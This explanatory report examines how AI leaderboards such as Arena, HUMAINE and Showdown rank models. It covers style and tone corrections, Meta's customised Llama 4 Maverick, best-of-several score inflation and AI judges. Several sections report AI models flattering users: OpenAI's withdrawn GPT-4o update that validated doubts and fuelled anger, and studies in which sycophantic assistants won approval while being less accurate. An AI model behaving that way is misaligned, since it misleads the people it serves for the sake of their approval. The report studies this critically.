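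Arena also publishes a confidence interval for each score and a "rank spread", the range of positions the model could plausibly hold, according to its guide (2026). For the week to 15 November, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,526 points, plus or minus 10, and Gemini 4 Argon at 1,522, plus or minus 5. Argon's margin was half as wide because it had almost five times as many votes. The intervals overlapped, so IT之家 treated the two as tied for first. Under the rule that Chiang and colleagues described in 2024, a model ranks below another only if their intervals don't overlap. By that rule, Meta's Muse Wonder, at 1,511 plus or minus 6, would also have shared first place, but only just.

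These intervals are the best reason not to take a four-point lead seriously, but they account only for chance in which votes came in. They would be just as narrow if all the voters shared the same irrelevant preference. Huang and colleagues found that rankings based on intervals were also fragile, although less so. On Chatbot Arena, they had to remove 29 votes instead of two to change which models shared first place.

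Arena partly addresses the problem of who votes and what they ask by publishing separate rankings for languages, subjects and particular occupations, and one that uses only prompts from expert contributors. The order can differ greatly between rankings. On the text leaderboard of 22 November, Gemini 4 Carbon was 25 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so it should win about 54 of every 100 battles between them. On the web development leaderboard a week earlier, Fable 5.2 was first and Carbon fourth, 70 points behind, which would give Fable about 60 wins in 100. Fable's effort setting differed between the two leaderboards, but this probably doesn't explain so large a reversal.

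Models are also further apart in web development, where the first was 134 points ahead of the tenth, compared with 29 on the text leaderboard that week. The models may differ more at programming. Voters can also see whether a website works, while most of them can't check an answer about medicine. For choosing a model to build websites, this ranking is a better guide than the one for text.

The company's testing of unreleased models is harder to defend as a way to produce a fair ranking. Developers can enter several versions under codenames, see how each one does and release the one they prefer. The top score among several versions is usually partly luck, as Eugene Goostman's may have been in 2014. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised private testing for letting large companies report only their best results. Arena replies that AI companies test many variations internally anyway, and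 that its own tests let the public influence which ones they release. Collecting new votes on the released version, and basing the published score only on those, would remove most of the luck.

Angelopoulos compares voting on Arena to democracy, because it "allows us to represent people". Arena's *FAQ* says that the best evaluations reflect diversity and lived experience, "not just expert opinion". This is a good reason to let everybody vote, especially on whether an answer is helpful or pleasant to read. But in most elections each person has one vote, and officials know who is eligible. On Arena, an enthusiast can vote a thousand times, while people who never visit the site have no influence. Polling companies correct for similar problems by giving more weight to groups that responded too rarely. Arena could do this for languages and topics, which it can identify from the prompts. To do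 it for age, occupation or country of origin, it would first have to ask voters for that information.

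## Llama 4 and GPT-4o in 2025: style and personality that win approval

Arena votes don't show why voters prefer an answer, and giving some voters more weight would change only whose preferences count. Voters may choose an answer because it is correct, because it is long and neatly laid out, or because it is friendly. In 2024 the site's operators began to estimate the effect of length and layout separately. In April 2025, Meta took second place on the leaderboard with a chattier model than the one it released. That same month, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users, who had liked it in tests.

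### How style control works

Style control estimates how much length and formatting sway votes and removes that part from the scores. LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced it in 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* takes the Bradley-Terry model and adds the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists. The method measures length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It expresses each difference as a share of the total:

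(amount in A's answer − amount in B's answer) ÷ (amount in A's answer + amount in B's answer)

If A writes 520 tokens and B writes 500, the result is 20 ÷ 1,020, or about 0.02. If A writes 40 and B writes 20, it is 20 ÷ 60, or about 0.33. The gap is 20 tokens both times, but a reader would hardly notice it in the first case and could not miss it in the second. LMSYS then puts the four differences, z1 to z4, on a common scale and adds them to the formula:

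P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θA − θB + γ1z1 + γ2z2 + γ3z3 + γ4z4))

Each γ is the pull of one style feature, which the computer estimates together with the strengths (θ).

The calculation can separate strength from style because the style of a model's answers varies. Suppose A beats B in 56 of 100 battles and usually writes longer answers. If A also wins 56 per cent of the battles in which their answers are equally long, its lead must come from something other than length. If A wins only half of those battles, and B tends to win when its answer is longer, the calculation attributes A's lead to length and gives the two models the same corrected score.

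Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the coefficients are scaled by standard deviation, as is usual, an answer longer by one standard deviation would win about 56 of 100 battles between equally strong models, equivalent to a lead of about 43 points on Arena's scale. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

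The table shows how some models' overall ranks, which could be tied, changed in 2024.

| Model | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, ranked level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the correction for length and formatting, and well below it afterwards. Claude 3 Opus gained more from the correction for formatting than from the one for length, so its plain layout had probably lost it more votes than its brevity had. LMSYS wrote that Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially, but the full correction left it sixth overall and moved it only from fourth to third on hard prompts.

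Style control adjusts for length without identifying why a longer answer won, so it can underrate a model whose longer answers are also better. LMSYS gives the example of a model that works through a reasoning question step by step, which makes its answer both longer and more likely to be right. A model may also write more about subjects it knows well. LMSYS said it planned randomised trials to address this.

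In an independent analysis, Liu (2026) tried to predict the winners of 98,000 Arena battles from 11 surface features, such as word count and bold text, without using the content of the answers. Given a random win and a random loss, the method ranked the win higher 65.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In battles between models with similar overall win rates, the figure fell to 58.5 per cent, and the coefficient for word count fell by 76 per cent. Much of the apparent effect of length on votes therefore seems to have come from battles in which the stronger model also wrote more.

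Liu concludes that formatting decides the winner when models are evenly matched and that the top of the leaderboard has become "a beauty pageant". The 58.5 per cent figure is too close to chance to support this conclusion. But a preference too weak to predict individual votes can still change the ranking of models that are only a few points apart.

### Tone, position and the correction now

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added tone and the number of emoji to the calculation. Google's AI model Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the answers into five grades of tone, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time and negative ones 78 per cent.

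These win rates probably exaggerate the effect of tone, because cheerful answers may also be longer or come from stronger models. In the regression, which controls for both, the coefficient for a very positive tone was only 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length. The coefficient for emoji was almost zero. Surprisingly, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54 per cent of the time. Arena suggests this is because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them, with prompts such as "Roast me".

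Tone is also hard to separate from content. In one of LMArena's examples of a very negative answer, a user asks when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the chatbot replies that nobody can transport a country and that the question is nonsense. The answer is blunt but correct, and a warmer one that invented a date would be worse.

LMArena said in April 2025 that it would soon add the correction for tone to all its categories. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which starts in July 2025, records no such change up to late October 2026, so a friendly tone apparently still counts in a model's favour. The text leaderboard still uses the correction for length and formatting. In 2026, andreferretti pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that a top-ten model was missing from the published data, and a maintainer added it. Arena left the correction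 off its search leaderboard in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat.

Arena added two other corrections in May 2026. It had begun turning some ordinary chats into battles between two models partway through, and found that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena now estimates both effects in the same way as the effect of length. The preference for the left is clearly a judge effect, because an answer's position on the screen can't make it better. This is less clear for the company preference, since an answer that continues in a familiar manner may suit the conversation better.

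### The two Mavericks

Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised one of them, Maverick, as having the best ratio of performance to cost in its class, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". LMArena took its scale from Elo, the chess rating system. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reported that the experimental version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Maverick that people could download was a different version, and users soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the one on the leaderboard.

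LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles so that people could judge the answers. The Decoder (2025) reports that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

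Meta had labelled the model as experimental in its announcement and on the leaderboard. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that no rule specifically forbade customised versions, and that Meta told The Verge it was experimenting with all kinds of versions. These points defend Meta better against the charge of secrecy than against the charge of misleading people, because Meta used the score to advertise Maverick's performance for its cost, and readers would naturally have assumed that the version Meta released would score about as well.

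The large drop in rank suggests that much of the score came from Meta's customisation. When LMArena corrected for style and tone together, the experimental version fell in the ranking and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. The experimental version's long, cheerful answers probably helped it more than its emoji, which had almost no effect of their own in LMArena's figures. Comparing the two Mavericks isolates the effect of manner less well than Jones and Bergen's Turing tests did, because Meta changed the model itself, possibly in more ways than its manner. In the Turing tests, the persona prompt changed GPT-4.5's manner but not the underlying model.

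Arena has since tightened its rules. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer who wants a launch score for a model that is not yet generally available must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can be evaluated again. This rule would have covered Maverick, whose tested and released versions differed. A developer can still train a model to please voters, provided it releases the same model it tested.

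A developer can also change a model's manner without retraining it, by changing its system prompt (the model's standing instructions). Under the 30 April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a developer could choose its model's system prompt. The current version no longer mentions this option.

### Publishing the best of several scores

Meta also tested versions other than Maverick. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 private Meta models on Chatbot Arena in March 2025, shortly before Llama 4's launch, and another 16 on the leaderboard for questions about images. Google had ten on the main site between January and March, and academic laboratories had none.

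Publishing only the best version's score inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. Suppose a company submits identical copies of a model whose true score is 1,400, and each copy's measured score is equally likely to be 1,390 or 1,410. A single copy scores 1,400 on average. With two copies, the better score is 1,410 unless both come out low, which happens a quarter of the time, so the best score averages 1,405. With five copies, all of them come out low only once in 32 attempts, so the best score averages just over 1,409, about nine points above the model's true score.

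The researchers, some of whom worked for the AI company Cohere, tried this on the real leaderboard with two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlapped and the difference was statistical noise. It was right about the noise, since with margins of about 21 points on each score, identical models would differ by at least 17 points about one time in four. But a company that publishes only its best score is exploiting that noise, so the reply supports the criticism.

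The size of the gain is more doubtful. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports simulated gains of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and that the spread determines the result. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That figure is plausible, since a rough calculation gives about 14 points for 50 identical models with 3,000 votes each, or slightly less if some votes are ties. The gain would be larger with fewer votes. If the margins were as wide as those in Cohere's test, the best of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high on average.

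In practice, versions usually differ, so choosing the best one selects for what voters like as well as for luck. The researchers also tested two versions of a larger model that Cohere's internal tests had rated about equally highly. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. LMArena argued that helping developers find their best models is good, and that any substantial gain must come from real improvement. But the best model on this leaderboard is the one voters prefer, so a company that tests 27 versions with different manners can find out which manner voters like most. Fresh votes would remove the part of its lead due to luck, but not the part due to manner.

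Developers can also train on Arena's data. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have voted the same way. It does show that a model can learn to do well on a particular kind of prompt without becoming much better in general.

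Both sides had an interest in the dispute, since Cohere's models competed on the leaderboard and LMArena was defending its main product. LMArena said that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as its systems could handle, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025. If so, smaller developers were allowed to do what Meta did, though few could afford to build 27 versions of a model.

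LMArena's first reply stressed that it published scores only for released models. Willison thought this missed the most interesting point, which was that leaving the other scores unpublished encouraged companies to pick their winners. The researchers had asked LMArena to publish every score permanently and to limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. LMArena has done neither, but since September 2025 it has marked the score of a model it first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released version.

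Luck that adds 11 points to a model's score after 3,000 votes would still add about five and a half after another 3,000 if the earlier votes stay in the calculation. Arena left out older votes in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on several leaderboards using only votes from that month onwards. It could do the same for every model tested in private.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

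On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. Within days it was clear that the update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

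OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. A model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably added to the problem. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the flattery worse in some cases.

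Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares responses to two versions of a product, and they seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not been asked to look specifically for sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over a few people's impressions and launched the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model".

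OpenAI called this the wrong decision. The experts' impressions were vague, but they were the only evidence that did not depend on users' approval or on tests designed for other problems. The A/B test was a poor check on the thumbs-up signal because both measured whether users liked the answers. If users tend to reward flattery, a model trained on their approval will flatter them and do well in a test of their approval. The leaderboard has a similar weakness when a developer trains a model on its votes.

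The timing of feedback also mattered, because a user presses a button after one answer, when a compliment may still be pleasant. According to OpenAI's first statement, quoted in the OpenAI forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Arena's short battles have the same limitation.

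OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality as a possible reason to block a launch, even when its metrics are good, and to give more weight to its testers' impressions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also said that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. This is true, but letting users choose a personality would not solve the problem if many of them chose a sycophantic one.

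### Do people choose to be flattered?

In some experiments, an AI's style and personality do win approval. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and then chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. Of these people, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected from random choice. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Many of them therefore seem to have cared more about feeling understood than about the quality of the advice.

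Flattery can also raise people's opinion of the answer itself. In two studies reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9 per cent higher in quality, on average, than other answers. One study used hypothetical situations and the other used live conversations, so the preference isn't limited to people reading about somebody else's problem.

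The most detailed comparison of accuracy and approval, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), used four versions of a single model, GPT-5.4-mini. An "objective" version put accuracy before agreement, one version was mildly sycophantic, another was strongly sycophantic, and a baseline had no special instructions. Naveed and Fain first tested them on factual questions while a simulated user pressed them to accept a different answer. The objective version was right 81.9 per cent of the time, the baseline 59.6 per cent and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7 per cent.

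About 200 people then each discussed three political questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the versions. Another 198 each used one version to get feedback on two emails they had written, including a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones. They rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the baseline.

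The two sycophantic versions did no better than the baseline, perhaps because the baseline was already quite sycophantic. On one test it agreed with users' stated opinions 71.7 per cent of the time, against 54.8 per cent for the objective version. So the study is better evidence that people dislike being challenged than that they want extra praise. It also can't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the conversations they rated did not include the factual questions, and questions about a four-day week have no agreed answer. Naveed and Fain cite earlier research that comes closer to showing this, in which raters sometimes preferred answers that agreed with the user even when those answers were no more truthful.

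In Liu's analysis of Arena votes, by contrast, a score for sycophancy did not help predict the winner. The score was a simple text feature and might have missed subtler flattery. The situations also differ, because someone who asks Arena for a Python script gives the model little to agree with, while someone describing a quarrel with a friend wants to hear that they were right. Voters may also notice flattery more easily when they see a plain answer beside it. An experiment could test this by showing the same answers one at a time to some people and side by side to others.

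### Style that helps the reader

A style that wins votes may also be useful. Numbered steps help someone installing software, and a friendly tone may keep a nervous beginner from giving up. LMArena argues that if private testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". This is largely right for a birthday message or a joke, where pleasing people is most of the purpose.

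For other tasks, an evaluation has to measure something besides approval. In their email study, Naveed and Fain had another AI model grade the finished emails without being told which version had helped. The grades did not differ significantly between the four versions. The objective version therefore got lower ratings without giving worse help, though its honesty did not lead to detectably better emails. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a modest difference. The result might also change for a harder task. Naveed and Fain mention other work in which a sycophantic assistant made it harder for people to correct their misconceptions about a technical problem.

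The same approach would work for headings, length and tone. Researchers could write one correct answer in two styles, randomly give each reader one version, and ask the reader to rate it and use it, for example by following the instructions or answering questions about the content. If headings raised ratings and also helped readers find what they needed, the extra votes would be justified. A leaderboard would have good reason to remove the effect of headings if they raised only the ratings. Style control can't make this distinction, because it deducts the same credit for headings that organise a long recipe as for headings on a three-sentence answer.

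## Expert panels, sampled publics and AI judges in place of the open crowd

Style control corrects votes after people have cast them. An organiser can also choose the judges in advance, as the Boston committee did in 1991 when it turned away applicants who knew about computers. Several evaluations from 2025 and 2026 choose their judges instead of accepting whoever visits a website. Some use specialists, some recruit people by age, ethnicity and politics, and some use AI judges, which are language models that compare or grade answers.

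### Specialists judging in their own field

In November 2025, Arena added an expert ranking, which counts only the hardest prompts from expert users. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares it with the general ranking, using data from 1 December and correcting for style. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 almost tied in the general ranking, with 1,460 and 1,465 points, but Opus led by 1,545 to 1,440 in the expert ranking. On Arena's scale, Opus should win about 49% of its battles with Grok on general prompts and 65% on expert ones.

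Both the voters and the prompts differ between the two rankings, so we can't tell from them whether experts have different standards or just ask harder questions. LMArena doesn't explain how it identifies an expert user. Harder questions probably explain part of the change, because "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, gained a median of 15 points in the expert ranking while other models lost nine. But the largest gain, 85 points, went to the version of Opus 4.5 without extended thinking.

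*How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used better information about the voters. It analysed 108,176 comparisons from Showdown, a leaderboard run by the data-labelling company Scale AI. The researchers took each voter's latest job title from a résumé and used a language model to sort the titles into 12 professions. Knowing a voter's profession improved predictions of their votes, even after controlling for the prompt's topic. On coding tasks, software engineers gave Anthropic's four Claude 4.5 models much higher scores than other voters did.

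With so many votes, even a small effect is statistically significant. The published test results correspond, very roughly, to a typical difference of two votes in 100 between one profession and the average voter, or one and a half after adjusting for topic. That is enough to reorder closely matched models but not to make a weak model look strong.

Even within one topic, specialists and lay people ask about different things. Technology professionals sent 30 per cent of all technology prompts, but half of those about running large-scale computing infrastructure. Healthcare workers asked about surgery and severe psychiatric disorders, while other people asked about tiredness, exercise and skin conditions. An engineer and a teacher who rank coding models differently may therefore have judged them on different kinds of coding tasks.

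Neither company reports how often specialists and lay voters agree when they judge the same two answers. The closest evidence is still Arena's 2024 comparison of voters with graduate students. Researchers could isolate the effect of expertise by having doctors and patients judge the same pairs of medical answers.

A vote between two answers also can't show whether either is good enough to use. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work tasks. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met its standard for employees, but a pairwise vote among the six would still have produced a winner.

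### How often do experts agree with one another?

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) directly measured agreement among specialists. They recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

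Baig and colleagues then checked how often the researchers preferred the same proposal as the two colleagues in the other discussion pair. The table groups the results by how confident the researchers said they were.

| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, two researchers agreed about as often as they would by chance. Overall agreement with outsiders was slightly lower after discussion. It rose only for judgments made with strong confidence, from 59 to 68 per cent, and with about 70 comparisons at each stage, that rise could be due to chance. The clearest finding is that experts who were still confident after discussing a proposal were worth listening to.

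In 17 per cent of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, which discussion can correct. In 23 per cent, the researchers had different expectations about how well a technique would work or how future AI systems would behave. In another 21 per cent, they disagreed about how much importance, novelty and practicality should count. More experience might settle the disagreements about techniques, but equally experienced researchers can still weigh novelty differently.

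For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often each proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree with the chosen answer on these pairs 77 per cent of the time. Because they picked clear-cut pairs, this figure overstates how often these experts agree in general.

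The estimate may also be slightly too low for the pairs it describes. Most pairs combined proposals on different questions, so the estimate often compares one outsider's score for the first proposal with another's score for the second. If one outsider marks more strictly than the other, the order of the two proposals can be reversed. On the 50 pairs where a single outsider had scored both proposals, Baig and colleagues found 83 per cent agreement.

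### A public recruited by age, ethnicity and politics

Researchers had already tried to find out who had expressed the preferences. For PRISM, a 2024 dataset, 1,500 people born in 75 countries filled in a survey about themselves. Most then talked to language models from a set of 21 and rated the answers. HUMAINE, a leaderboard from the recruitment company Prolific, has far more participants but covers only the United Kingdom and the United States.

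*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE. Prolific recruited 23,404 people in 22 groups, defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation, and paid them £9 an hour. Each person chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models side by side, at least three times. They then picked the better model overall and on four separate qualities, or declared a tie. Participants made on average barely more than one comparison each, so a small group of enthusiasts could not dominate the result as it can on Arena.

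The ranking uses an extended Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties and for the voter's background. For two models A and B:

η = (θA − θB) + (uA − uB) ÷ √3

P(A wins) = e^η ÷ Z, P(tie) = ν ÷ Z, P(B wins) = e^−η ÷ Z, where Z = e^η + e^−η + ν

As before, θ is a model's general strength. The new term u is the sum of three adjustments to that strength, for the voter's age, ethnicity and politics. The number ν reflects how readily people declare ties. If two models are equally strong for a voter, η is zero and the chance of a tie is ν ÷ (2 + ν). A ν of about 0.22 would then give ties 10 per cent of the time.

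Finally, the calculation weights each group by its share of the census population. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 battles judged by people under 55 and in 45 of 100 judged by older people. If a tenth of the voters are 55 or over, A wins 58.5 per cent of all battles. If that group makes up a third of the population, A's weighted win rate is 55 per cent.

Age mattered most of the three traits. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In Britain it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was first overall and among older people in both countries, so first place varied less across groups than the places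 below it.

Many of the 28 models were too close to separate, so a slight difference in taste can move such a model several places. The number of places a model moves is therefore less informative than the comparison between traits. The closeness of the models affects all three traits equally, so it doesn't explain why age stands out. However, HUMAINE did not divide people by education or occupation, and one of these might split the verdicts more than age does.

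Petrova and colleagues also found that people often picked an overall winner even when they saw no difference in how well the models did the task. Participants aged 55 and over declared a tie on task performance and reasoning in 39 per cent of comparisons, but an overall tie in only 12.5 per cent. So in at least a quarter of their comparisons, they preferred one model overall despite judging the two equal on the task. They may have decided by style, since people of all ages declared far fewer ties on communication.

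On trust, ethics and safety, 65 per cent of comparisons were ties. The models may have been equally trustworthy, or voters may have had too little evidence to tell them apart, because a chat about sport or cooking gives a model few chances to behave badly. Even a representative sample of voters can't judge these qualities from conversations that don't test them.

Prolific sells access to participants, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of voters matters, but it has published the data so others can check. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses HUMAINE votes on 15 models. The largest ethnic group cast 14,266 of these votes and the smallest cast 1,392. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, so the smallest group cast only about 13 votes per pair. When a group has few votes, HUMAINE's calculation pulls its scores towards the average. This prevents a few odd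 votes from producing an odd ranking, but it can make a minority's tastes look closer to the average than they are.

### Volunteers voting in the middle of their own chats

Scale AI's Showdown collects votes from people who are already using a chatbot. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reports that the voters are unpaid Scale AI contributors in more than 100 countries, who get free access to leading models in return. As they chat, they are occasionally shown a second answer from another model and asked which is better. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), they can decline before they see either answer.

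These voters have a better reason to care about the answer than a paid participant who has to think of a topic. Their votes are also less concentrated than those of a crowd of enthusiasts, since people who made fewer than 20 comparisons each supplied 95 per cent of the total. However, the voters are far from a cross-section of the public. Almost 89 per cent have a degree, their median age is 31 and only 7 per cent are 55 or over. If age divides opinion as much as HUMAINE suggests, Showdown's overall ranking mainly reflects the tastes of educated young adults.

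The chosen voters still preferred long answers. An answer won 67 per cent of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other, and 20 per cent when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. The company therefore corrects for length and formatting, as Arena does, and also for loading time, because its voters tended to prefer the slower answer. The table shows how some ranks changed in September 2025.

| Model | No correction | Length only | Length, formatting and loading time |
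|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 8 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the winner on HUMAINE, led here too until Scale AI corrected for length. HUMAINE doesn't correct for length, so its ranking may still reflect a liking for long answers, though one measured in a more representative sample. Scale AI suggests that its voters preferred slower answers because they took a wait as a sign of careful thought. But slower answers may also be better, so correcting for loading time, like correcting for length, may remove real differences in quality.

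Showdown publishes separate rankings by country, education, age and language. The joshuaberkowitz.us blog post *SEAL Showdown* reports that ChatGPT did best among people aged 30 to 50, while younger and older people favoured Claude and Gemini. The post gives no scores, so the differences may be small. Neither Showdown nor HUMAINE compares age with profession, and their results on age and profession can't be compared with each other because the two evaluations measured them differently.

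Separate rankings are useful to someone who knows which group they belong to, but a company choosing a few models for all its customers needs one list. *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes that no sufficiently large group should prefer the same excluded model to every model at the top of the list. Suppose 60 per cent of voters like three chatty models best, and the other 40 per cent prefer a terse fourth model to all three. A pooled score could put the chatty models in the top three places. Under the paper's rule, the terse model would have to replace one of them if 40 per cent counts as large enough.

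### How an AI judge compares answers

To use a language model as a judge, a developer gives it a question, two answers and usually a list of criteria, and asks which answer is better. The model replies with a choice or a probability. It can judge thousands of pairs without anyone recruiting human judges, and it can apply the same criteria each time.

The order of the answers can also sway an AI judge. When Baig and colleagues swapped the two proposals in a pair, models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. A model might give a proposal a 60 per cent chance in one position and a 35 per cent chance in the other. The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and take the average, which cancels the advantage of position. But the models most sensitive to order also matched the experts least well after averaging, so their original judgments probably had little basis.

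AI judges that grade one answer at a time can be far too lenient. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compares models' verdicts on research proposals with those of experts. With a standard prompt, Meta's older open model LLaMA-3.3-70B passed every proposal the experts considered sound, but caught only 5.4 per cent of the weak ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it caught 55.6 per cent of the weak proposals but passed only 74.4 per cent of the sound ones.

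A Turing test judge who calls nearly every hidden party human makes the same kind of error. The average of the two success rates rose from 53 to 65 per cent under the stricter prompt, so the model could tell strong proposals from weak ones to some extent but had not been fully using that ability. Whoever writes an AI judge's instructions is therefore partly responsible for its verdicts. Pairwise comparison avoids this problem, as it does with strict or lenient human judges.

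AI judges are also known to favour longer answers and answers they wrote themselves. A researcher can test for the first bias by padding an answer without adding information. The second is harder to establish, because a model that rates its own answers higher than people do may be biased or may have detected something people missed. *TASTE* can't resolve this, because Claude Opus 4.6 wrote both proposals in every pair, so a preference for its style would not favour either one.

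AI judges may have learned their preference for longer answers from the human votes and ratings that developers use in training. Showdown's voters clearly had the same preference. But AI judges also differ from human voters. Petrova and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which people favoured answers that shared their views and paid less attention to errors, while advanced models gave more weight to correctness and harmlessness. An AI judge with these priorities could be a useful check on a crowd that rewards flattery, though it might poorly predict which answer the crowd would enjoy.

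### AI judges on the safety proposals

*TASTE* mainly tested whether AI judges could replace experienced researchers in choosing between research proposals. The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choices on 60 per cent of the 92 pairs, compared with the estimated 77 per cent for people. The other models did about as well as chance. Baig and colleagues put the margin of error for each model at roughly ten percentage points.

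Even the 60 per cent is weak evidence of skill, because the best of 19 models guessing independently on 92 pairs would score about 60 per cent on average. In Fable 5's favour, its score rose from 48 to 60 per cent when it had more time to reason, and a similar rise occurred when it scored proposals one at a time. But both results come from the same small set of pairs.

Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues note that both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. This suggests that general progress in AI does not automatically bring better agreement with these experts. The lowest score was about 41 per cent, roughly what the worst of 19 models would get if all of them were guessing.

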